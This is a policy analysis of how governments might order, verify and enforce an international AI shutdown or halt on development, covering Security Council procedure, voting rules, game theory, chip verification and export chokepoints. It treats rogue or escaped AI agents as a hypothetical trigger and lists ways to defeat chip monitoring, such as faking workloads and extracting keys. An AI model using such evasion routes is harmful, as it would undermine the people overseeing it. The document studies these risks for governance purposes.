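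The UN Security Council's five permanent members only partly overlap with the countries whose cooperation a shutdown would need. The United States and China have most of the installed chips, so a shutdown that either opposed would probably fail even without a veto. Russia has little AI computing power but could veto one. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany hold only occasional, temporary seats, and Taiwan is not a UN member. The Council would depend on some of these governments to stop chip production but would not guarantee them a vote on the decision.

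The Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and its second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Its September 2026 meeting was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. Bengio told Council members that they faced a threat none of them could contain alone, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

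The permanent members disagreed about what to do:

- France, which had called the meeting, wanted common rules within the UN.
- Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, called for a single set of global standards.
- The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that worries about control were no reason to pause development or constrain it with a new global governance structure, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).
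- China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against exclusive technology blocs and defended each country's freedom to choose its own AI.
- Russia's representative wanted each state to decide on its own controls, and any dialogue to proceed by consensus among governments, as 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, reported.

Kratsios also said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A year earlier, he had rejected "centralized control" by international bodies, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. Given the American and Russian positions, the Council is unlikely to accept a standing power to shut AI down. A disaster might change both governments' minds, but the Council would then have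 to write the order during the emergency.

The Council has once set up a measure that a veto could not block. In 2015 it lifted sanctions on Iran but let any state in the nuclear agreement bring them back by complaining that Iran had broken its promises. The sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to stop them, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China disputed their validity. A similar resolution could let a few governments trigger an AI shutdown with a much shorter delay. The permanent members would have to agree to it before any of them knew whose systems it would affect first.

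### False alarms and alarms raised for advantage

A false alarm could start with an authorised security test that another country mistakes for an attack, or with ordinary criminals whose hacking looks like the work of an escaped agent. An attacker could also forge logs to provoke a shutdown, perhaps to disable the AI that defends a bank or a power grid. The attacker would have to fool only one government if any single government could order the shutdown.

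Nuclear warning systems offer some guidance on how to check an alarm. In November 1979 the computers of the North American air defence command showed a large Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had entered the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and ended the alert within minutes. They could do this because the satellites and radars did not depend on the faulty computers. For AI, the equivalent might be comparing a developer's logs with records from the cloud provider, the network operator and the victim.

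Governments may also raise an alarm because a shutdown would help them. A worldwide shutdown would idle about seven times as much computing power in the United States as in China, so American officials would be suspicious of a Chinese alarm. President Trump has said he is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Chinese officials might likewise suspect that an American proposal for a long halt was meant to preserve that lead.

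An agreement could discourage false accusations by requiring the government that raised an alarm to stop its own comparable systems first, hand over its evidence within hours, and pay part of the cost if the alarm proved false. A country with few chips would lose little by stopping its own systems, so other governments would have to rely more on its evidence. But officials also have reasons to withhold evidence. The US government, for example, refused to show why it thought an ASML machine was in China. Inspectors with access to secret material might help if both sides accepted them.

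Penalties should not be so high that governments stay silent when they are unsure. Too many mistaken alarms would also make governments less likely to vote to stop. If each government's chance of voting to stop in a true emergency fell from 0.8 to 0.6, the three-vote rule would catch only 68% of emergencies instead of 94%.

### Authority delegated in advance

Five cabinets are unlikely to meet, study technical evidence and vote within an hour. Each government could instead appoint an official who is always on call and may order certain measures without asking the cabinet first. Governments would find it easier to delegate this power to their own officials than to a foreign or international one, whose orders might have no force in domestic law.

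Stock exchanges already use a form of advance delegation. For most of the trading day, a 7% fall in the main share index automatically stops trading on American exchanges for 15 minutes, without anyone having to decide whether the fall is justified. This happened four times in March 2020. The rule works because everyone can see the index and trading soon resumes. AI has no comparable index, so an official would still have to judge whether an incident met the trigger. Making a pause the default, as OpenAI does with its 30-minute rule, could reduce the delay this causes.

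A two-stage rule could combine speed with caution. Any two of the five officials could order a 72-hour stop, and extending it would require votes from three governments. On the earlier assumptions, at least two officials would order a stop in 99% of true emergencies and 8% of false alarms. If, after three days of investigation, each government would vote to extend the stop with probability 0.95 in a true emergency and 0.02 in a false alarm, the group would extend nearly every justified stop and fewer than one in 10,000 mistaken ones. About one false alarm in twelve would still cause a three-day interruption.

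Such a rule would also fit some national laws. In Taiwan and South Korea, where emergency orders need the legislature's approval, legislators could consider the evidence while a short stop was in force. In the United States, Congress would have to create a clear power over domestic services before a president could delegate it.

If governments delegate shutdown authority to officials in advance, an attacker could impersonate an official or steal the credentials, and a government could use the emergency power against a company or publication it disliked. Requiring two officials from different countries to approve a shutdown would reduce both risks. Governments would also be wise to agree beforehand on which systems the officials may stop, for how long, and who reviews the order afterwards.

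### Narrow and wide orders

The number of votes required could depend on how much an order would shut down. One official could reasonably order a single customer's account blocked, because a mistake would do little harm. Closing every large data centre in five countries would interrupt hospitals, banks and public services, so it makes sense to require more votes.

Narrow orders also need fewer governments to carry them out. If a rogue system runs in only two countries, and each has a 90% chance of complying, the order succeeds 81% of the time, compared with 59% for five countries. But officials must know where every copy of the system is. If they shut down two sites and miss a copy at a third, the order may only warn the system to spread further.

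Officials could widen the order as evidence arrived. They might begin with the suspected accounts and models, continue with the data centres that had exchanged data with them, and finally close all large sites in the affected countries. Holding a new vote at each step would take time. A standing agreement could let officials widen the order automatically when they found a new copy of a suspected model, up to a limit the governments had set beforehand.

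A halt on development calls for a different kind of order. Broad consent matters more than speed for this decision, and the governments could spend weeks debating it. A halt ordered on a false alarm would do less damage per day than a wide emergency shutdown, because most services would keep running, but it might last for years.

### Who may order a restart

The five governments would need a rule for ending a shutdown as well as one for starting it. If a shutdown lasts until all five agree to lift it, any one of them can prolong it indefinitely, whereas if it expires unless all five agree to renew it, any one can end it by refusing.

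The Security Council had the first of these problems with its 1990 sanctions on Iraq. The sanctions had no end date, so lifting them required a new resolution, which the United States or Britain could veto. Most of the trade restrictions lasted until 2003. The Council has since often set time limits on sanctions. For an emergency AI shutdown, a short time limit with renewal by majority vote would prevent any one government from deciding alone when the shutdown ends.

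Letting a halt on development expire automatically could be dangerous, because the reason for the halt might remain. Governments could instead agree on conditions for lifting it. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research that combined DNA from different organisms. Bostrom and colleagues recount that the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where scientists agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. The researchers belonged to one profession and the pause lasted less than a year, so governments competing over AI would find it harder to do the same.

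Before a restart, investigators would have to find the cause, repair it and look for surviving copies of the system. They might never be certain they had found every copy. A reasonable test would be whether restarting risks less harm than staying shut down. People who had lost access to medical or emergency services would judge that differently from people who feared another attack.

Services could return in stages, as Mythos 5 and Fable 5 did, and a joint order could give priority to hospitals and other essential users. Sites would also have to reconnect gradually to avoid overloading the grid. Developers should not resume frontier training just because essential services have returned, since stopping and restarting training involves different risks from stopping and restarting those services.

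Governments would dispute the order in which countries restart. A country that resumed training a month before its rivals could gain a lasting advantage, and each government might restart early because it expected the others to. A common restart date would remove that advantage only if each government could check that the others had waited.

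## Countries that refuse or secretly keep running

Any agreed date for stopping or restarting AI can fail if a country holds out, either by refusing to join the shutdown or by joining and secretly continuing to run AI. Other governments can bargain with a country that refuses openly, but they have to detect cheating before they can respond to it.

### Stopping and running as a game

Suppose two countries each decide whether to stop their AI or keep it running, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives one country's payoffs, and the other faces the same numbers.

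| | The other country stops | The other country runs |
|---|---|---|
| This country stops | 4 | 0 |
| This country runs | 3 | 1 |

If a country thinks there is a probability *q* that the other will stop, stopping is worth 4*q* on average and running is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*, so stopping is better if *q* is above 50%. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each country is willing to stop once it is sure enough that the other will. Switching off every installed chip, the weakest-link task described earlier, has the same structure.

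Now suppose that running alone is worth 5, perhaps because it would bring a lasting military lead. Running is then worth 5*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*, which is always 1 more than stopping. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries run and get 1 each, though each would get 4 if both stopped. Reassurance doesn't help, because a country would run even if it were certain that its rival would stop.

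Once one country has visibly stopped, the other does better by stopping too if they are in the assurance game, but by continuing to run its AI systems if they are in the prisoner's dilemma.

### How views of AI risk change the payoffs

Whether a government faces an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma depends largely on how dangerous it thinks AI is. Suppose running alone is worth 5 if all goes well, but has a probability *x* of ending in a catastrophe that is 50 points worse. Running alone is then worth 5 − 50*x* on average.

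- A government that puts the risk at 1% values running alone at 4.5, so it always runs.
- At 4%, running alone is worth 3, as in the assurance game.
- At 10%, running alone is worth nothing, and stopping pays if the other country is more than 20% likely to stop.

The danger of AI gives a country less reason not to run its own if a rival is already running one, because the rival's AI would threaten both countries either way.

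In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%. They think this should be enough to make governments stop, but acknowledge that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, published on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a 2025 MIRI book, predicts that cheating would come mainly from governments that regard superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, as a strategic asset.

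If one government puts the risk at 1% and the other at 10%, the first will run whatever the other does. The second, knowing this, will run too, because running gives it a payoff of 1 instead of 0. Convincing only the more worried government therefore achieves nothing.

AI Frontiers' guest commentary *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) gives two reasons why a country may gain less than it seems from running alone. Mass unemployment, AI-assisted terrorism and rogue agents would hurt both the country and its rival, whichever of them built the AI. A country that raced ahead would also struggle to keep its discoveries secret, so its rival would soon catch up. The secrecy argument is weaker for the United States, because a rival that stole an American model would still have far fewer chips to run it on.

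A country's incentive to keep running also depends on the kind of shutdown. If a rogue system is attacking two countries, neither gains much by leaving it on. During a years-long halt on development, a country that kept training could build a large lead, so a prisoner's dilemma is more likely.

### Checks, penalties and shared benefits

Three kinds of measure can turn the prisoner's dilemma back into an assurance game. Checks are the most useful. Suppose they catch a country that runs alone with probability *d*, early enough for the other to restart, so that both end up with 1. Running alone is then worth 5 − 4*d* on average, and stopping alone is worth *d* instead of 0. Stopping pays if

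*q* > (1 − *d*) / (3*d*).

If the checks catch a quarter of cheats or fewer, no level of confidence that the other country will stop is enough to justify stopping. If they catch 90%, a country needs to be only about 4% sure. The table compares checks with a penalty for running alone and with a benefit that both countries receive only if both stop. In every case, each country gets a payoff of 1 if both keep running.

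| Version of the game | Both stop | Run alone | Stop alone | Confidence needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game | 4 | 3 | 0 | Over 50% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 5 | 0 | No confidence is enough |
| Dilemma with checks that catch half of cheats | 4 | 3 | 0.5 | Over 33% |
| Dilemma with a penalty of 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 | Over 50% |
| Dilemma with a shared benefit of 2 | 6 | 5 | 0 | Over 50% |

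Checks do more than the penalty because they also protect a country that shuts down, which can restart if it learns that another is cheating. A penalty matters only if a country expects to suffer it. If there is an even chance that the others will impose it, it has to be twice as large to have the same effect as a certain one.

In every version, a country's best response to a rival that keeps running its AI systems is to keep running its own. Two countries that distrust each other could therefore both continue, even with good checks and heavy penalties.

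### How far China is behind

How much a country gains by running alone depends partly on how soon it would overtake the one that stopped. Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They expected the next competitor to catch up within a couple of years if both countries paused but did nothing to stop others.

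Newer estimates mostly put China three to eight months behind the United States in AI. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four or more than 14. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4, a leading Chinese model from spring 2026, about eight months behind. DeepSeek itself estimated three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. On hacking tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found recent Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind closed models. That gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*.

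In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which placed above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a popular ranking of text models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. However, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 trailed the best American models at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It failed to take full control of the target in any of 41 exploit tasks, while the best models succeeded in 20 on average.

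Estimates for its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, depend heavily on the test. The model reached the level of a closed American model within 93 days, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). But it scored 47 on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Qi Ruifeng's December 2026 commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng. Artificial Analysis had added harder tasks to the index in late October, and the Kimi model ranked fourth in the world on the old version and twelfth on the new one.

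The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the measured gap also depends on the method of comparison. Scores rise in jumps as new models come out, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one. Researchers can compare it with the next American model above or below, or fit smooth curves to both countries' scores.

Six months is still a reasonable estimate of the gap between released American and Chinese models, but it is a less reliable forecast of what would happen in an American pause. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate China's homegrown capabilities from those it derives from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage or the distillation of American models. During an American pause, Chinese developers could keep distilling existing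 American models if these stayed online. They might catch up on schedule and then slow down because they would have no newer models to copy.

Recent events suggest this dependence is substantial. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, missed a planned November release partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, according to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). On 19 November the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to restrict Chinese companies' use of large numbers of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access completely.

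The United States would lose less from a slowdown than from a halt. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) argues that the main American advantage is computing power, of which the United States has about nine times as much as China. Epoch AI's earlier figures imply a ratio of seven. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could then work at about half speed and still keep pace. Parrack considers how this might go wrong, for example if China pooled its computing power and American companies could not, or if export controls failed.

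If American research ran at a fraction *s* of China's speed, a seven-month lead would last 7/(1 − *s*) months. That is 35 months at 80% of China's speed, 14 at half, and only seven if American research stopped completely, so Parrack's case for slowing down does not extend to a unilateral halt.

### Penalties on countries that stay out

Scher and colleagues propose that member countries first deny non-members AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and act against smuggling. Members could then apply diplomatic pressure, economic sanctions and visa bans, and directly disrupt dangerous projects if all else failed. Countries that joined could receive protection and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

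If the United States and China both supported such penalties, most other countries would probably join. The other countries have about 18% of the world's AI computing power, and few could replace imported chips. Since the next competitor might need a couple of years to reach the frontier, a chip embargo would have time to take effect. But it would not remove chips already installed. A country with 1% of the AI chips shipped by the end of 2025 would have about 200,000, enough for a frontier training project.

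Penalties would be much weaker against China because the United States already restricts its access to the best chips, and a penalty that is in force anyway gives a country no reason to comply. China did still have some access to lose. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China was lawfully buying large volumes of advanced AI chips and using foreign cloud services to get around export controls. The November rule targeted this cloud access but was not tied to a request for a halt.

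Washington could instead offer to relax its chip controls if China stopped training. In the game, this would be a shared benefit rather than a penalty. It would be risky, because China would keep the chips if the agreement collapsed. The two governments haven't tried such a bargain, and Bessent kept export controls out of the September talks.

If the United States refused to stop, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could withhold machines, chips and materials, but all four depend on American military protection. China could withhold rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets and many electronic parts. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them, and some foreign car factories briefly stopped production. Even if all these countries acted together, most of the world's installed AI chips would still be running in the United States.

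Sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them, and a determined government can endure them for years. North Korea carried out five more nuclear tests after UN sanctions began in 2006. In an emergency that lasts hours or days, penalties would matter only if governments had announced them beforehand.

### What other countries can see

A country that secretly breaks a shutdown has to hide buildings, electricity, chips and people. The table shows how well different methods could reveal them.

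| Method | What it can show | What it can miss | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Large data centres, their heat and their power lines | Small or underground sites | In use |
| Electricity records | Large, steady demand | Small sites and sites with their own generators | Utilities have them, but may not share them with foreigners |
| Chip makers' records | How many chips exist and who first bought them | Resale, smuggling and false reports of scrapped chips | Companies keep them, but no international body collects them |
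| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is, if it responds | Chips that stay offline, and most older chips | Early products, not compulsory worldwide |
| Inspectors | The hardware at a site, and its work if they can read the logs | Sites they don't know about | Possible now, but no agreement gives foreign inspectors access |
| Automatic checks on use | Whether chips are only running finished models | Depends on the design | No adequate prototype |
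| Whistleblowers and spies | Secret projects of any size | Projects where nobody talks | In use |

The largest data centres are hard to hide. The If Anyone Builds It website notes that one with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city and gives off a distinctive heat signature. A government could put one inside a mountain, but would still have to supply the power. The website estimates that 10,000 chips on diesel generators would need about one tank truck of fuel a day, and 200,000 would need 20. By the same ratio, 1,000 chips would need one truck every ten days, which would attract little attention.

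1,000 chips would draw about a megawatt before cooling, roughly as much as 800 American homes. An ordinary factory can use that much, so inspectors might not be able to identify the chips from electricity records. During a shutdown, a meter reading of zero would not prove that the computers are off, because they could be running on backup power. Inspectors would also have to check the generators or look for heat from the cooling equipment.

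Chip makers' records would help inspectors find chips at sites that satellites had missed. AI Frontiers proposes requiring the leading producers to hand over their production and sales records, which inspectors would compare with the chips that each country declares. This could reveal a large undeclared data centre but is less likely to reveal a small one. About 20 million chips had been shipped by the end of 2025, so the records would have to be accurate to one chip in 20,000 to show that 1,000 were missing. If 1% of the chips failed in a year, inspectors would also have to confirm that those 200,000 chips were really scrap.

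Location checks could narrow the search. A trusted server sends a chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that could show which country a chip was in. Scher and colleagues caution that such tools are at an early stage and that owners could decline to update their chips. A missing reply could mean that the chip is hidden, broken or disconnected.

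Physical inspections need no new technology. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could start at once by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to check that no chips are removed. A proposal in AI Frontiers would go further by placing American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. They could question staff, examine equipment and read internal messages, code and computing records, but not change anything. Most AI companies already keep detailed logs, so inspectors would mainly need permission to read them.

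Governments might object that foreign inspectors would learn trade and military secrets. AI Frontiers argues that staff turnover, published research and espionage already spread most commercial secrets. That may persuade some companies, but it doesn't address military secrets. The Pentagon, for example, would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors at an xAI data centre. AI Frontiers also suggests that inspectors use a company's own AI agents to search its records. A dishonest company could tamper with those agents, so inspectors would be safer bringing their own.

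Even thorough inspectors can confirm only what a country shows them. A country can show that a declared data centre is off, but it can't easily show that it has no others. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, lists the burden of proving a negative among the main difficulties of checking an AI agreement.

### Checking what running chips are doing

A complete shutdown is easier to check than a halt on development, because inspectors can see whether a machine is on. If a halt leaves existing services running, they also have to tell whether a chip is running a finished model or training a new one.

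The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets three demanding standards for automatic checks. Its author would want at least one of them in place before trusting such checks to slow training substantially:

- The chips account for more than 95% of their computation by proving what work they did or what their memory holds, which leaves little room for training.
- The system wipes the chips' memory every few minutes, so a training run keeps losing its progress.
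- Inspectors recompute the chips' outputs elsewhere, closely enough to leave less than 0.01% of the capacity for hidden messages. Without this, chips in different places could disguise training data as ordinary answers.

The author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards. A government could also attack the monitoring equipment. AI Frontiers mentions faking workloads, physically extracting secret keys and using lasers to alter single bits in a chip. It concludes that human inspectors would be good enough for several years while engineers developed better tools. That is plausible for large companies that admit inspectors, since a big training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks and many employees would know about it. Inspectors would have much more trouble detecting a small project in a building they didn't know about.

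### What 1,000 hidden chips could do

Suppose a country hides 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. During training, each performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, roughly 40% of its peak speed. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. The hidden chips would reach that total in

10^24 / (1,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds,

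or about 29 days. Sixteen chips, the most that the proposal would let anyone keep together outside monitored sites, would need about five years. They cost around $500,000 in 2025.

Better algorithms shorten these times because developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold. The table shows how long the hidden chips would need to match what 10^24 FLOP can achieve today.

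| Years of better algorithms | 1,000 chips, sixfold a year | 1,000 chips, threefold a year | 16 chips, sixfold a year | 16 chips, threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 days | 29 days | 5 years | 5 years |
| 1 | 5 days | 10 days | 10 months | 20 months |
| 2 | 19 hours | 3 days | 7 weeks | 7 months |
| 3 | 3 hours | 26 hours | 8 days | 10 weeks |

After one year at the faster rate, the hidden chips could finish the run between two monthly inspections. After three years, five chips could do in a month the work that once took 1,000.

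A model at this level would be well behind the frontier, so it might not be dangerous. Matching a run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times larger, would take the 1,000 chips about eight years with today's algorithms. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, it would take 80 days after two years of progress and about 13 days after three. A limit on hidden chips that seems safe at the start of a halt could therefore become too loose within a few years.

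A halt would probably slow these gains. Developers need chips to run the many experiments that lead to better algorithms, and some improvements help only in large training runs. A secret team would also have to use part of its computing power on failed attempts. But sudden advances are possible. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the required operations about sevenfold on its own.

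A country could also spread its chips among many small sites. Sixty-three groups of 16 chips would total just over 1,000, and each would be within the proposed limit. Training over the internet is slower than training in one building, but in 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a ten-billion-parameter model on machines on three continents. An agreement would therefore have to prohibit linking small groups together, which inspectors would find harder to check than the size of each group.

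For these reasons, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, and use interviews, intelligence and whistleblower programmes to enforce the ban. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. A secret project would need some of them, and any of them might report it. If each team member independently had a 2% chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be 64% for a team of 50 but only 18% for a team of ten.

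## What happens when one country or a few act alone

A government that cannot persuade others to join a shutdown, or does not trust them to comply, has three ways to act without general consent. It can withhold a chokepoint it controls, force foreign holders of chokepoints to cooperate, or disable a rival's AI projects.

| Action | Who could take it | What it could stop | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
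| Withhold a chokepoint | The Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United States, China | New chips, but not installed ones | China's rare-earth licences of 2025 |
| Force foreign holders to comply | Mainly the United States | Exports by companies that need American technology | The 2020 rule that cut Huawei off from TSMC |
| Disable a rival's AI project | Countries with strong cyber or military forces | Particular projects, probably for a limited time | The sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment, which came to light in 2010 |

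### Proposals for middle powers

Middle powers, such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, have some influence over AI but cannot match the United States or China. In *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, Behrens and colleagues think these countries may make a "Vassal's Wager" by siding with a superpower and hoping that it keeps control of its AI and still respects their sovereignty once nobody can resist it. The paper instead proposes a coalition that tries to stop superintelligence everywhere, without waiting for either superpower to join.

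Members would accept a system for checking AI development, such as the one Scher and colleagues propose, and put pressure on countries outside it:

1. They would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them.
2. If a non-member's research crossed agreed red lines, they would tighten the export controls, then move to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation.
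3. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence, on the grounds that the research was an imminent threat comparable to an armed attack.

All members would take each step together, so that outsiders could predict the response and could not easily single out one member for retaliation.

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. The Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have about 11% of world GDP and less than 4% of the population. With the rest of the EU and the United Kingdom, they would pass 20% of GDP but still have only about 9% of the population. The coalition would need India, or several other populous countries, to reach the population threshold.

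Behrens and colleagues hope that one superpower might eventually join in order to isolate the other. They acknowledge that the plan depends on timing, because a superpower that believes superintelligence is within reach may accept even complete economic isolation for a chance of total victory.

A 2026 essay from Forethought, a research organisation, advises middle powers to use the same chokepoints mainly to secure access to the best American AI. In return for that access, they would help the United States stay ahead of China. If Washington refused, they would threaten to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. A pause in AI development is a secondary demand, to be made if the United States seems about to dominate everyone else. According to the essay, Washington might refuse it.

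The essay also suggests that allies could eventually demand kill switches on American data centres. These would let foreign governments shut down American AI, but their main purpose would be to enforce the United States' promise of access. The threat to supply China also conflicts with a halt on development, because carrying it out would redirect new chips from the United States to China.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team says a coalition doesn't need every country to join if it controls advanced chips, fabs and cloud access. This is reasonable if the coalition includes the United States. A coalition without the United States would lack most of the cloud companies and installed chips. Those chips would keep running after the fabs stopped production, which would give the United States time to retaliate.

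### Why ASML gives the Dutch little leverage

The Netherlands should be the middle power best placed to act alone, since nobody else can build ASML's EUV machines. Dylan tests this in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a May 2026 post, using interviews with former senior American and Dutch officials who negotiated between 2022 and 2024 over sales of ASML's older DUV machines to China.

The Dutch may have had some influence. The United States restricted its own toolmakers in October 2022, partly to show allies that it would share the cost. After a deal in January 2023, the Dutch government still let ASML ship DUV machines to China for about a year. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023.

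But the former officials told Dylan that the two governments had agreed on the timetable in advance, and that the Dutch revoked licences soon after Washington learned how many machines ASML was shipping. They said American officials could have imposed an extraterritorial rule from the start, but waited mainly because President Biden wanted to preserve alliances. Some also worried that foreign companies would design American parts out of their products. None of the former American officials mentioned fearing Dutch retaliation.

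A Dutch threat to stop EUV deliveries would be hard to believe because ASML depends heavily on the United States. ASML gets its light source from San Diego and inspection tools from San Jose, has a large research centre in Connecticut, and makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. If the Dutch stopped deliveries, the United States could cut off these inputs, leaving ASML with few machines to sell to anyone. The United States could then extend the dispute to finance or military protection.

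Dylan concludes that a middle power has real leverage only under three conditions:

- The leading power cannot easily replace what the middle power withholds.
- Losing it costs the leading power more than it costs the middle power.
- The middle power can withstand retaliation for as long as the dispute lasts.

ASML clearly satisfies only the first. South Korea and Taiwan would probably have even more trouble with the third. About 28,500 American troops are stationed in South Korea, and Taiwan buys most of its weapons from the United States. Chatham House, a London think tank, considers alignment with a superpower the most rational choice for some countries that face acute security threats.

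These negotiations were about trade, so they are weaker evidence of how governments would act in an emergency. A Dutch government that expected AI to kill its citizens might accept the loss of ASML's business. Several holders acting together would also be harder to punish than one. But each would have a reason to settle with Washington before the others did, and Washington could offer generous terms to the first to leave.

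### How quickly the United States can force allies to comply

The same negotiations show that compelling other countries can be slow when the stronger country wants to keep them as allies. The Dutch published controls on the most advanced DUV machines in June 2023. That October, the United States claimed jurisdiction over some less advanced Dutch machines if they contained any American parts and were bound for advanced Chinese fabs. The Dutch adopted the same restriction themselves in September 2024, which ended the need for the American rule. By then, 23 months had passed since the first American controls, and Chinese fabs had used much of that time to stock up.

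The United States could act faster if it gave less weight to its allies' consent, and the MATCH Act would set deadlines for doing so. But even a fast export rule would only stop companies from supplying goods and services. It would not give American officials the power to enter a data centre in Rotterdam or Seoul and shut it down.

### Nexperia, where a head office did not control its factories

In 2025, the Dutch government used compulsory powers against Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. On 30 September, the economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act for the first time since its adoption in 1952. The United States had extended its sanctions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies the day before, as Bloomberg Law's *Dutch Seize Chinese-Owned Chipmaker in First Use of 1952 Law* (2025) reported.

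For one year, Nexperia could not change its assets, intellectual property, business activities or staff, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Karremans could also block or reverse company decisions. The government suspected the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, of improperly moving technology and money to a foreign company. In a separate case, an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang and put nearly all the company's shares under a trustee's control. Ordinary production could continue, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025).

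China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, on 4 October according to Caixin Global's *China Netherlands Tussle Over Nexperia Threatens Global Auto Supply Chain* (2025), or on 14 October according to Taylor Wessing. About 70% of Nexperia's shipments had come from a single plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

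The shortage soon reached countries that had no part in the dispute. Honda halved production at its plant in Ontario, Canada, on 27 October and planned to stop it three days later. On 29 October the European carmakers' association warned that its members might have to halt production within days, according to TTNews (2025).

The United States and China then settled the immediate problem in a wider trade deal in which China promised to let exports resume. The two countries informed the Dutch government of the result, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025* (2025). Karremans suspended the order on 19 November, 50 days after issuing it. The Dutch government called the suspension a constructive step in response to Chinese goodwill, while Taylor Wessing thinks pressure from the car industry may have contributed.

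Nexperia did not recover. Its head office had stopped sending wafers to the Chinese plant in the autumn of 2025. The Chinese unit found local suppliers and, after 330 days, announced a complete domestic supply chain for two types of product, according to DIGITIMES's *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days* (2026). The unit's chief executive put local sourcing at nearly 100%, according to 任's *Nexperia China meldet Durchbruch nach niederländischem Lieferstopp* (2026), written for a Chinese state outlet. That figure may be too high, since the unit has an interest in sounding independent. Still, the Dutch company recorded $1.18 billion in one-off losses after losing control of five Chinese subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Its 2025 revenue was $2.04 billion.

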